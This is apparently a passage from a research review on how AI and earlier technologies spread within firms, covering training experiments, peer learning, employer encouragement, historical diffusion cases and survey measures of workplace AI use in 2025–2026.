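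Training may therefore matter more for how well people use AI than for whether they start. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the assistant everyone in the study used. Morning pairs wrote a one-page plan however they liked. Each employee then had ordinary training in Copilot's features and wrote a second document alone. Afternoon pairs had to discuss the plan on a video call and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. Before writing the second document, they had training in treating AI as a "thought partner" instead of a search engine.

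Afternoon pairs, who were meant to use Copilot together, handed in far fewer plans than morning pairs, and their plans were of lower quality. Of the 165 afternoon participants whom the researchers could classify, 77 never met their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. The "thought partner" training, by contrast, was associated with higher quality among the best individual documents. Neither finding is secure, because the two groups worked at different times of day and an AI model graded the documents, giving marks that were sensitive to length. Everyone in the study also received some training and already had Copilot, so the study cannot show whether training increases adoption.

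A World Bank experiment looked more directly at how knowledge about AI spreads within an organisation. In *Evidence Transmission*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma planned to include about 6,254 staff at the bank's Washington headquarters, in 511 divisions of about 12 people each. In three-quarters of the divisions, one randomly chosen person, the seed, would learn about a study in which ChatGPT had made professionals faster at writing tasks. A week later, the researchers would ask the seed's colleagues what they knew about such research.

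The experiment also randomized whether the seed was senior or junior, and whether the seed read that the study came from MIT researchers and a leading journal. Some seeds saw survey answers from a group of staff in which 75 percent had used ChatGPT for work, while others saw answers from a group in which 20 percent had. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026) report in *How Do Organizations Learn?* that evidence given to senior staff spread significantly further, as measured by engagement with the material and how well colleagues remembered the study. Changing what seeds believed about the study's credibility, or about how many colleagues used ChatGPT, had no detectable effect.

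This need not contradict the result from Malawi, where ordinary farmers were the best teachers only when they could earn a reward. Nobody rewarded the World Bank's seeds for telling colleagues or told them that colleagues would be asked, so the fairer comparison is with the unrewarded teachers in Malawi. After a year, knowledge of the new methods was 7 to 9 points higher in villages with unrewarded lead farmers than in the comparison villages. With unrewarded peer farmers, the gain was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. People of higher standing may pass on more without a reward, perhaps because informing others is already part of their role. The World Bank experiment is better evidence about the spread of information than about adoption, because a colleague can remember a study about ChatGPT without ever using ChatGPT.

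### Does employer encouragement explain who uses AI?

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that employers strongly influence AI adoption. They surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries, and found in early 2026 that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent of Europeans. Differences in workers' characteristics, occupations, industries and firm size accounted for a little over half of the gap. Whether workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI accounted for 80 percent of the gap on its own, and for almost all of it when combined with those other differences.

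That figure comes from a simple multiplication. Suppose encouraged workers are 40 percentage points more likely to use AI than others, and the share of workers who get encouragement is 20 points lower in Europe. Encouragement then "accounts for" 40 percent of 20, or 8 points of the gap. The result is the same whether encouragement leads people to use AI or something else causes both.

Encouraged workers were much more likely to use AI than other workers. Among those whose employer provided neither AI tools nor AI training, 47 percent of encouraged workers used AI, against 10 percent of the rest. Among workers with neither encouragement nor training, 21 percent of those given tools used AI, against 10 percent of those without them. Training did not predict use once Bick and colleagues controlled for encouragement and tools.

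These are workers' own reports, and Bick and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. Managers may encourage AI mainly where it is already useful or where staff have already adopted it. A claims handler who uses an AI assistant every day is also more likely to notice and remember an email from head office recommending it.

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, puts more emphasis on the workers. The study uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 people in 35 European countries in 2024, when 12 percent used generative AI at work. Use was much more common in occupations with many tasks that a language model could speed up. This link was stronger for men, graduates, people whose work involved more problem-solving, and people with more say at work, such as those whose managers consulted them before setting objectives and who could apply their own ideas. Workplace training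 made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors, but the survey asked about training in general, not AI courses.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Henseke did not measure employer encouragement and had no American data, so the study cannot rule out encouragement as an important reason for the gap with the United States. It found that having a say at work helped to explain differences between workers, but not differences between countries within Europe. Bick and colleagues did not measure how much say workers had. Firms that consult their staff may also be more likely to encourage them to try AI, in which case each study could be picking up part of what the other measured. Timing may matter too, because many employers had no policy on AI in early 2024 and workers who used it then had often started by themselves.

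Both studies cite the same German research to support different but compatible claims. Henseke uses it as evidence that workers adopt AI informally, while Bick and colleagues point to its finding that workers were almost twice as likely to use AI programs that their firm had formally introduced.

An employer could help show how much encouragement raises AI use by encouraging some teams, chosen at random, a few months before the others. Until someone does, the 37-point difference in use between encouraged and other workers is best treated as an upper estimate of the effect. But even if only half of it is causal, encouragement would still raise use by about 18 points, more than rewarded peer farmers added for pit planting in two years. Much of the delay in adopting AI would then depend on when managers decide to encourage it, and they could shorten that delay quickly.

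## How do technologies spread inside a firm after it has bought them?

An employer can buy a tool in a day, but its staff may keep doing most of their work the old way for years. Within-firm diffusion is the spread of a technology through a firm's workers and tasks after the firm first uses it. Stoneman (2018), in *The diffusion of innovations*, calls it "the poor relation" of research on how technologies spread between firms. Existing studies suggest that learning from colleagues is only one of several things that determine its pace, and often not the main one.

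### Counting firms and counting output

Suppose 70 percent of the firms in an industry own a new machine, and each owner uses it for 20 percent of its output. If the owners are about as large as the other firms, the industry makes 14 percent of its output with the machine (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). In a survey on whether firms use the machine, 70 percent will say yes, which is five times the share of output made with it.

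The survey would also be a poor guide to changes in use. If all the remaining firms bought the machine and used it just as lightly, the machine's share of output would rise from 14 to 20 percent. If no more firms bought it but the existing owners doubled their use, the share would rise to 28 percent, while the survey result would stay at 70 percent.

Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, in British engineering and metalworking. They found that many years after the tools first appeared, most firms could be using them while the industry made only a small share of its output on them. They also projected the figures back in time and concluded that spread within firms had lagged behind spread between firms throughout.

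British firms adopted the internet in a similar way. In *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK*, Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman estimated from a government survey of 8,173 firms that 83.2 percent were using the internet for business in 2000. But 57.5 percent had only a basic online presence or looked up information, and just 25.6 percent took orders or traded with other businesses through a website. Even that figure probably overstates how extensively firms used the internet, because a firm that had sold a single item online would count.

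But firms sometimes use a technology lightly because they have little need for it, rather than because they have more to learn. A quarry with six regular customers, for example, gains little from an online shop, even if its owner understands the internet well.

### Diesel locomotives

The economist Edwin Mansfield's 1963 study, the best known of the early studies of diffusion within firms, followed American railways as they replaced steam locomotives with diesels. *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield 1965) gives the main results. It took about fifteen years for all the major railways to begin using diesels. In a random sample of thirty railways, going from 10 percent diesels to 90 percent took nine years on average, but six railways needed only three or four years, and three needed fourteen or more.

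In Mansfield's model, a railway replaces some fraction of its remaining steam locomotives with diesels each year. The fraction is larger when diesels are more profitable and seem less risky. Mansfield could not measure how risky diesels seemed to managers, so he assumed that this perceived risk fell as managers watched other railways use diesels and as their own diesel fleet grew.

Railways that started later converted faster, as did those with more ready money. Together with profitability and size, these factors explained about 70 percent of the variation. The estimate for profitability was much less precise, and the tendency of smaller railways to convert faster could have been due to chance. But Fuentelsaz, Gomez and Polo (2003), in *Intrafirm diffusion of new technologies*, list several later studies, on subjects from steel casting to shop scanners, in which larger firms were also slower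 to extend a technology through the whole business. Since Mansfield found that large firms tend to start sooner, a count of adopters may be most misleading for them.

Late starters may have been quick because they had learned from the pioneers. *Competitive Diffusion*, a later economic analysis of the same locomotives, also attributes their slow spread to the cost of getting information from other firms. But late starters could also buy better diesels, and Mansfield describes improvements in their power, cooling and wiring after the war. When he measured how much railways used their diesels instead of how many they owned, the age of their steam locomotives mattered too.

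Whichever explanation is right, the managers who bought the locomotives did the learning. Drivers could not choose when to switch from steam to diesel. The case is therefore weak evidence that workers adopt a technology by learning from one another. It also shows that a management decision can take nine years to carry out when each step is expensive, which is less of a problem with software licences.

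### More knowledge or more profit?

Economists have two main explanations for why a technology spreads slowly inside a firm. The first is that people are unsure about the technology initially but learn from each use, and they extend it until it covers all the work it suits. Economists call this epidemic learning, because the technology spreads like an infection. The second is that the technology is worth more for some tasks than for others, and a firm extends it only to tasks where it is profitable.

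Suppose a workshop makes five kinds of part. A new machine saves £10 an hour on the first part, £8 on the second, then £5, £3 and £1, and it costs £6 an hour to own and run. An owner who knows these figures uses it for the first two parts. If the cost falls to £4, the owner adds the third part, and at £2 the fourth, so use doubles without anyone having learned anything.

Suppose instead that the machine cost £2 an hour from the beginning, but the owner knew only that it worked for the first two parts. The owner then found by experiment that it worked for the third, and heard about the fourth from a foreman. A chart of the machine's use over time could look exactly the same as in the first workshop, but a good teacher would have speeded up its spread here, whereas the first workshop needed a lower price.

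Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, tested whether profitability or epidemic learning explained how deeply firms in Britain used computer-controlled machine tools. Their results fitted the profitability explanation and gave little support to epidemic learning. Depth of use was related to the firm's size and to whether it also used complementary technologies and management techniques.

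Earlier work on the same question found more mixed evidence. Stoneman and Battisti (1997), in *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies*, also found little support for Mansfield's model, but they did find that the time since a firm first used a technology was among the factors linked to how extensively the firm used it. Growing knowledge could explain that link, but so could falling prices. Karshenas and Stoneman (1993), in *Rank, Stock, Order, and Epidemic Effects*, found strong evidence of learning in the spread of these machine tools from one British firm to another. So learning may better explain when a firm first buys a technology than how extensively the firm then uses it.

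The researchers in these studies did not observe people teaching each other. Battisti and colleagues explain that researchers often use the number of years since a firm first adopted a technology as a proxy for what it has learned. By this measure, two workshops that have each owned a machine for ten years have learned the same amount, even if the operators in one compare notes every day while a single operator in the other keeps the knowledge to himself. Weak results for epidemic learning may therefore be partly due to poor measurement.

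If the profitability explanation holds for AI, a claims handler who uses an assistant only for letters may do so because the assistant is bad at estimating claims, not because the handler is poorly informed. Coaching from colleagues would then do little to deepen its use, but a better model could deepen it within weeks.

### The football makers of Sialkot

The people who know a technology best sometimes don't want their employer to use it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) discovered this by accident in the Pakistani city of Sialkot, where firms make about 30 million footballs a year (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*).

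A standard soccer ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a press and a hand-held metal die. Unlike hexagons, pentagons don't fit together neatly, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 percent of a sheet on them. The researchers designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, giving about 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. They estimate that it lowers a firm's total costs by about 1 percent, a useful saving when profit margins average 8 percent. The typical firm could recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

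In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, chosen at random, and spent half an hour at each showing a cutter how to use it. Another 18 firms got the die's value in cash, and 79 got nothing. The researchers planned to study how the idea spread from the first group to the others. But after 15 months, only five of the 35 firms and one of the 79 had made more than 1,000 balls with the die.

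Lack of awareness cannot explain this, since all 35 firms had the die and had seen it work. Of the 18 that gave reasons for not using it, ten said the main one was that their cutters were unwilling.

The cutters had good reason not to want the new die. More than 90 percent of firms paid them purely by the piece, and the die has to be placed more carefully. In later tests, they took about 27 percent longer to cut a sheet with it. Unless the owner raised the rate, the firm would keep the savings and the cutter would earn less per hour. The one firm that adopted the die without being in the first group paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus, and it ordered 32 of the dies in those 15 months.

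Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listened to cutters who had an obvious interest in the answer. In the model, a new die can be slower with no savings, slower but cheaper overall, or faster. Owner and cutter both want to reject a die that is slower and saves nothing and to adopt one that is faster, so the cutter's advice is usually worth following. It is bad for the owner only when a die is slower but cheaper overall, as this one was.

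In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of them, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, a one-time payment of about a month's earnings for each. To get the full amount, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the die well.

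Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 that got the offer had adopted the die, and none of the other 13 had. Counting every firm that got the offer, including those that turned it down, the researchers estimate that the offer raised adoption by 32 percentage points. About a year after the experiment, the estimate was 27 points and significant only at the 10 percent level, partly because a firm without the offer had adopted the die by then.

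At one factory, a cutter told the researchers privately that the die gave him 10 to 12 extra panels per sheet. When the owner asked, the cutter said "only 2 to 4". The owner then had him cut a sheet on the spot, which produced 275 pentagons, and the firm later adopted the die.

These are small numbers of firms, and the experiment changed more than the payment. Owners also heard why their workers might object, received free material to practise on and saw the die being used. The experiment is good evidence that the whole package worked, but not of how much the payment contributed by itself. The factory visit suggests that the demonstration mattered a great deal, and the payment gave the cutter a reason to do it properly.

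Owners' beliefs about the die depended on what experienced workers told them, which is a kind of social learning. But this learning slowed adoption, and more conversation of the same sort would not have helped. The delay lasted as long as workers had a reason to discourage the owner, and a modest payment could remove that reason.

With AI, by contrast, a handler whose AI assistant halves the time a letter takes may keep quiet about it for fear that the manager will double the target. Atkin and colleagues cite earlier theory that workers on piece rates hide labour-saving discoveries for this reason. AI could then be in wider use than managers realise, leaving them less time to supervise it than they think.

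### Salespeople who had to ask for help

Learning between colleagues had a large effect in a field experiment reported in *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020). The experiment took place in an American sales company's call centre, where agents sell television, phone and internet services. The company assigns calls at random, so differences in sales are mostly due to the agents. Agents at the 75th percentile earned the firm about 48 percent more per call than those at the 25th. Managers and agents thought this was partly because some agents knew better techniques, such as which products to offer together.

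The experiment covered 653 agents in two offices and lasted four weeks in the summer of 2017. The researchers paired every agent with a randomly chosen partner and assigned whole sales teams to one of four conditions:

- Some pairs simply saw their joint results on public display, as a comparison group.
- Some had short meetings, with a worksheet that told them to discuss their difficulties and write down their partner's advice. Pairs who completed it could meet again over a free lunch.
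- Some could earn rewards for raising their joint sales.
- Some had both the meetings and the rewards.

During the four weeks, agents who had meetings brought in 24 percent more revenue per call than the comparison group, and agents who had only rewards brought in 13 percent more. Adding rewards to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had had meetings, with or without rewards, were still selling 18 to 21 percent more. Those who had had only rewards were back to normal, which suggests that they had worked harder for a month without learning much. These figures come from the working paper. In the journal version, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues put the gain from meetings more cautiously at over 15 percent, again lasting at least 20 weeks.

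Several details suggest that the gains came from learning rather than better morale. Weaker agents gained most when their partner was a stronger one. Between 72 and 82 percent of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as what to do when a customer fails a credit check, and the agents whose worksheets did had the largest lasting gains. Stronger agents did not lose sales by helping weaker ones.

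Agents could already have gotten the advice from people in the same office. They told the researchers that they knew who the best sellers were and believed that help from them would raise their own pay. Awkwardness seems to have kept them from asking. One agent described an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings had given her an excuse to approach one of the company's best sellers.

Unlike the farmers in Malawi, the sales agents didn't need a reward to teach, perhaps because they already knew what to say and the company had arranged the meeting.

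The call-centre study gives the best evidence in this group that workers learn from one another, but its agents were improving at a job they already did rather than adopting a new technology. The closest parallel with AI is therefore an agent who already uses an assistant and learns from a colleague how to get more out of it or catch its mistakes. Such learning can stall for years if workers are reluctant to ask for help, but a manager using worksheets sped it up within a month. The argument that slow learning gives people time to oversee AI assumes that employers won't speed it up.

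### Redesigning the work

Some technologies spread slowly even though everyone has heard of them and wants them to succeed. The economic historian Paul David made this point in 1990 about electricity in American factories. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899, and they provided only a little over half in the early 1920s.

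A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings. But this often meant building a new factory, and David argues that it did not pay to scrap an old one that still ran well.

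Profitability was the main reason, though learning also played a part. Somebody had to work out the new layouts, and owners needed engineers and architects who had built such factories before. The scarce knowledge was how to reorganise production, which a worker could not pick up by watching a coworker.

New processes and new ways of organising work still tend to go together. Stoneman describes a survey of 1,497 British firms in 2009. Some had changed their products or processes, and some had changed their management, marketing or organisation. Sales grew faster at firms that had done both than at firms that had done only one or neither. Well-run firms may make more changes of both kinds and also grow faster, so this does not prove that the combination caused the growth.

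The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have described how productivity figures dip and then rise when a firm redesigns its work around a new technology. They call this the productivity J-curve because the line on a chart looks roughly like a J. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units of output. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work, and output falls to 90. The redesign is valuable but isn't counted as output, so productivity seems to have dropped by 10 percent. Two years later all 100 people are back at their usual jobs and produce 115 units. Productivity now seems to have jumped, although part of the gain is a return on the earlier redesign.

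An AI assistant may cut the time an insurance office takes to draft a letter from twenty minutes to five, but the customer still waits a week if the letter spends most of that week in a supervisor's queue. The office gains much more once it changes who approves what, which could take years even if claims handlers quickly learn from each other how to use the assistant.

A delay of this kind gives overseers much more time before AI runs whole processes, such as settling claims from start to finish, than before individual workers come to rely on it. Claims handlers can start using AI-drafted letters long before anyone reorganises the office, so flat productivity figures are poor evidence that workers have not started using the tools.

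## How widely and how deeply is AI used at work now?

In autumn 2026, about a quarter of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. A little earlier, about half of American employees told the pollster Gallup that they used it at work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 69 percent and notes that recent estimates differ more than tenfold. Much of the difference comes from whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

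### The latest figures

The Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys. It divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys them in rotation, one group every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the results for all firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) averages six surveys at a time to get steadier figures for firms of different sizes.

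Gallup asks employees how often they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate national survey of workers, and Equitable Growth's 2026 summary with the same title gives the survey's latest total. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) includes figures from Ramp, a business payments company that counts how many of its customers pay for AI.

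| Source | Question, in brief | Population | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census data in Kent Applied | Did the business use AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | US businesses with employees, except farms | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census data in Kent Applied | The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | The same | 19 October to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
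| Census data in Willison | Did the business use AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | US firms with 250 or more staff | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Census data in Willison | The same | US firms with 5 to 9 staff | The same | 21.1% |
| Ramp data in St. Louis Fed | Did the business pay for an AI product or service? | Businesses that use Ramp | September 2026 | More than half |
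| Yotzov and colleagues | Does your firm use AI? | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Gallup | How often do you use AI in your role? | US employees | August 2026 | A few times a year or more: 53%. A few times a week or more: 32%. Daily: 16% |
| Equitable Growth | Do you use generative AI for your job? | US workers aged 18 to 64 | May 2026 | 45% |

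Firm size explains part of the gap between the share of firms that use AI and the share of workers who do. If nine firms have 10 staff each and one has 110, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10 percent of the firms use it, but 55 percent of the staff work for a firm that does. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra questions about AI that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. They found that about 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

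Firms also seem to miss some of what their staff do. In the same survey, 23 percent of firms, employing 41 percent of workers, said their staff used AI for work tasks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41 percent of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. If both figures are right, either every worker at the firms reporting staff use used it, or many users worked elsewhere. Some users work for the government, which the Census survey does not cover. Others probably work for firms where the person who filled in the form did not know that staff used AI.

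The executives' figure of 69 percent is harder to reconcile with the Census results. Large firms cannot explain the gap, because even among American firms with 250 or more staff, only about 30 percent told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI. A likelier reason is what people count as AI. Until October 2026, the examples in the Census question were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. A manager who uses ChatGPT to tidy up emails may not recognise it in that list. The executives most often reported generating text with language models, and more than two thirds of them used AI themselves in a typical week. Only about 10 percent of the businesses that were asked the extra Census questions answered them, which could also distort the Census figures.

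The St. Louis Fed describes the Ramp result as "more than half of all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who may be quicker than most to buy new software, so the index could be too high for American business as a whole. It could also miss some users because it leaves out free tools and AI features built into other programs.

Gallup's 53 percent includes anyone who uses AI a few times a year. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a two-year study by Gallup and two other organisations in which 54 percent of employees had not used AI at work at all, so 46 percent had. This seven-point difference between two Gallup studies is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

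### When the Census Bureau changed its question

Before 17 November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". An insurance office that used AI only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The reported share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent when the survey question changed, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. A government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so there are no figures from the weeks just before the change.

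Survey figures can therefore be compared only when the question was worded the same way. With the same wording, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, and the share of large firms rose by about ten points between February and October. The Bureau draws a new sample every summer, but the overall figure barely moved when it did so in July 2026, so the change of sample does not seem to explain the rise. The apparent rise from 10 to 25 percent of all firms in a year spans the change in wording, so it is not a reliable measure of growth in AI use. The same is true for large firms, whose share went from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026, largely because of the wording.

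The second change was to the question's wording. An executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in the survey it began sending out on 19 October 2026, though the question adds that SI was formerly called AI. The Bureau also gave new examples, including marketing, coding, customer service and forecasting. The unfamiliar name might lead some firms to answer no, while the more recognisable examples might remind others of AI they use.

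The share of firms using AI was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the first two with the new wording. The new wording has made no obvious difference, but two surveys are too few to rule out a small effect. The figure also fell by 1.4 points in a fortnight in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same. Until there are more results, a rise or fall of a point or two between early October and later surveys is not evidence that AI use has changed.

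### Many users, few heavy users

More American workers are using AI, and those who use it are using it more often. In August 2025, 45 percent of employees used it at least a few times a year, 23 percent at least a few times a week and 10 percent daily, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later the figures were 53, 32 and 16 percent. The share of employees using AI at all grew by less than a fifth, while the share using it daily grew by about three fifths, though most employees still do not use it every day.

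How often people use AI is a poor measure of how much of their work involves it. Bick and colleagues came closer to measuring this with a survey of about 14,000 workers. They asked each worker for their exact occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks for it in a government database, and asked which ones they did and which ones they regularly used AI for. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI for something. But among the workers who do a given task, the share using AI for it exceeded half for fewer than 3 percent of tasks and never exceeded 70 percent.

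AI use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3 percent) and preparing research reports (60.7 percent). No one in the survey reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. Some office jobs also had low rates. Only 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, although a common measure of which jobs AI could help with predicted 61 percent. Equitable Growth's summary suggests that privacy rules and the cost of errors limit AI use in work with sensitive records.

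No task comes close to having AI used by everyone who does it, so people doing much the same work must differ a great deal in whether they use it. Age, sex and education explain little of this difference. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and they think learning to use AI for one task makes it easier to use for the next. Workers could learn this way from their own experience, without help from colleagues. The people who started early may also have been those with the most to gain, in which case six months of experience would not lead everyone else to use AI for as many tasks.

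Firms' use of AI is shallow too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in no more than three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent and IT at 41 percent. Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. Among firms whose staff used generative AI for particular tasks, 85 percent mentioned writing or editing, and about half mentioned searching for information. Two thirds of firms using AI said it only helped with tasks and did not replace or create any.

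Tabarrok reports from the same survey that 64 percent of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, while 15 percent had trained existing staff and another 15 percent had built new workflows. Most adopters therefore resemble the factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else.

Yotzov and colleagues found equally light use among executives, who averaged 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4 percent of a forty-hour week. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and about nine in ten reported no effect on productivity. The executives were mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, so their own use may not reflect that of their staff. They would probably also miss a small gain, or one temporarily hidden by redesign costs. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4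 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years.

Even so, Bick and co-authors' *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that generative AI had spread at work faster than the personal computer had after its launch. But personal computers were expensive and employers usually had to buy them, whereas many workers could open a chatbot on a computer already on their desk. The study found that 27 percent of workers at the end of 2024 had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and estimated that it was assisting between 1 and 7 percent of working hours.

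### Growth inside firms that already use ChatGPT

Surveys are a crude way to measure how fast use deepens, because people have to remember and report it. OpenAI has direct records of its customers' use. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens produced by ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that an organisation buys and manages for its staff. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model writes.

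Output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. At firms that had adopted by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If total output was 100 in June, it was 700 by March, with 400 coming from those firms and 300 from new customers. Each group therefore added 300, or about half of the growth.

Fourfold growth in text does not mean that AI did four times as much useful work. More staff may have started using ChatGPT, each person may have asked it more, or newer models may have given longer answers. The starting level of use is also unknown, so a firm whose output quadrupled could still be a light user if it began at one short letter per person per month.

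Use accelerated in early 2026 at firms that had adopted the tool in different quarters. If colleagues teaching each other had been the main cause, growth should have depended more on how long each firm had had the tool. Chatterji and colleagues think the acceleration reflects something that affected customers generally. A better model, a change in the product or a wave of publicity could have had that effect. Learning between colleagues may still have contributed to the steadier growth before then.

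Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of weekly users in the average firm, and engineers and other technical staff about 11 percent. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. This is another reason to doubt that executives' hours represent those of their staff. Among listed American companies, larger ones were more likely to have adopted ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. Large firms often followed the same pattern with earlier machines.

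The records leave out a good deal:

- They do not cover personal accounts, cheaper subscriptions, software that firms build on OpenAI's models, or any other company's AI. If staff moved from personal accounts to the firm's account, output would rise in these data without any rise in total use.
- They do not show what share of the people in each role use ChatGPT, because OpenAI can see who is active but not how many analysts or engineers the firm employs.
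- They say little about AI agents, since almost all of the output came from ChatGPT and similar tools, not from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing that customers use more of its product over time, though it is the only organisation with these records.

### Tools from the employer and tools from home

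AI enters workplaces both through employers, who choose a tool and give it to their staff, and through workers who start using it by themselves. A claims handler can use a free chatbot in a browser for months before the insurance office buys any AI tool, whereas railway workers could not use diesel locomotives until the railway bought them.

The best evidence on the balance between the two comes from Germany. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) reports a representative survey of about 9,400 employees, conducted between July and December 2024. Of these employees, 64 percent used AI at work at least occasionally, although surveys of German employers had found that only between 10 and 25 percent of establishments used it. About a third of the employees who used AI said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. That is about 21 percent of all employees, which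 is within the range that employers reported. So the employers may have answered accurately about the tools they had provided, while most use involved other tools.

The 64 percent figure from Arntz and colleagues includes workers who used AI only rarely. Only about 20 percent of the German employees used it "often" or "always". The study also counted translation programs, voice assistants such as Siri and robots that work alongside people. In Henseke's European survey from the same year, the figure for generative AI alone was only 12 percent. The surveys cover different countries, but the broader definition must explain much of the gap.

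Among people whose employer had provided their main AI tool, 45 percent used AI often or always, compared with 23 percent of other users. The first group also reported more training, larger productivity gains and more supervision by AI, such as software that assigns tasks. Specialised tools, such as those that produce diagnoses, were more common in this group too, whereas more than four fifths of both groups used AI for text. Arntz and colleagues conclude that employers deepen the use of AI but do not widen access to it. The conclusion about depth is plausible, but employers may provide tools, like encouragement, mainly where AI is already useful.

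The survey did not establish whether employers had forbidden, allowed or never thought about the main tools that workers got elsewhere, so these workers were not necessarily hiding their use. But an employer that relies on its list of software licences to see who uses AI would miss them.

The German figures are two years old, and employers have since become more active, at least in the United States. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 47 percent of American employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41 percent a quarter earlier. One in five did not know whether their organisation had done so. The share using AI at least a few times a week rose more slowly over the same period, from 28 to 30 percent.

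## Do workers take up AI because their colleagues do?

Long before chatbots, programmers told researchers that watching a colleague was one of the best ways to discover a new tool. Henley (2026) argues in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI* that AI habits pass between coworkers in the same way. Researchers can now check this on thousands of people using employers' records of AI use. Workers are much more likely to start using an AI tool when people around them already use it, but the records do not show how much of this their colleagues cause.

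### First use among Microsoft's engineers

Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest study of the question, used company records to see which engineers began using Copilot CLI, an AI agent that takes written instructions and carries out commands in a text window called the command line. Microsoft's engineers had used other versions of GitHub Copilot inside their code editors for several years, so the study covers the adoption of a new kind of AI tool by people who already had an older one.

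Eligible engineers had a software engineering job title and had not used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded anyone who had ever held a licence for Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic, as well as two large divisions with broad access to it. They followed the rest until 29 April. Soon afterwards Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose Claude Code. In a longer study, engineers forced to switch to Copilot CLI would have looked like ordinary adopters.

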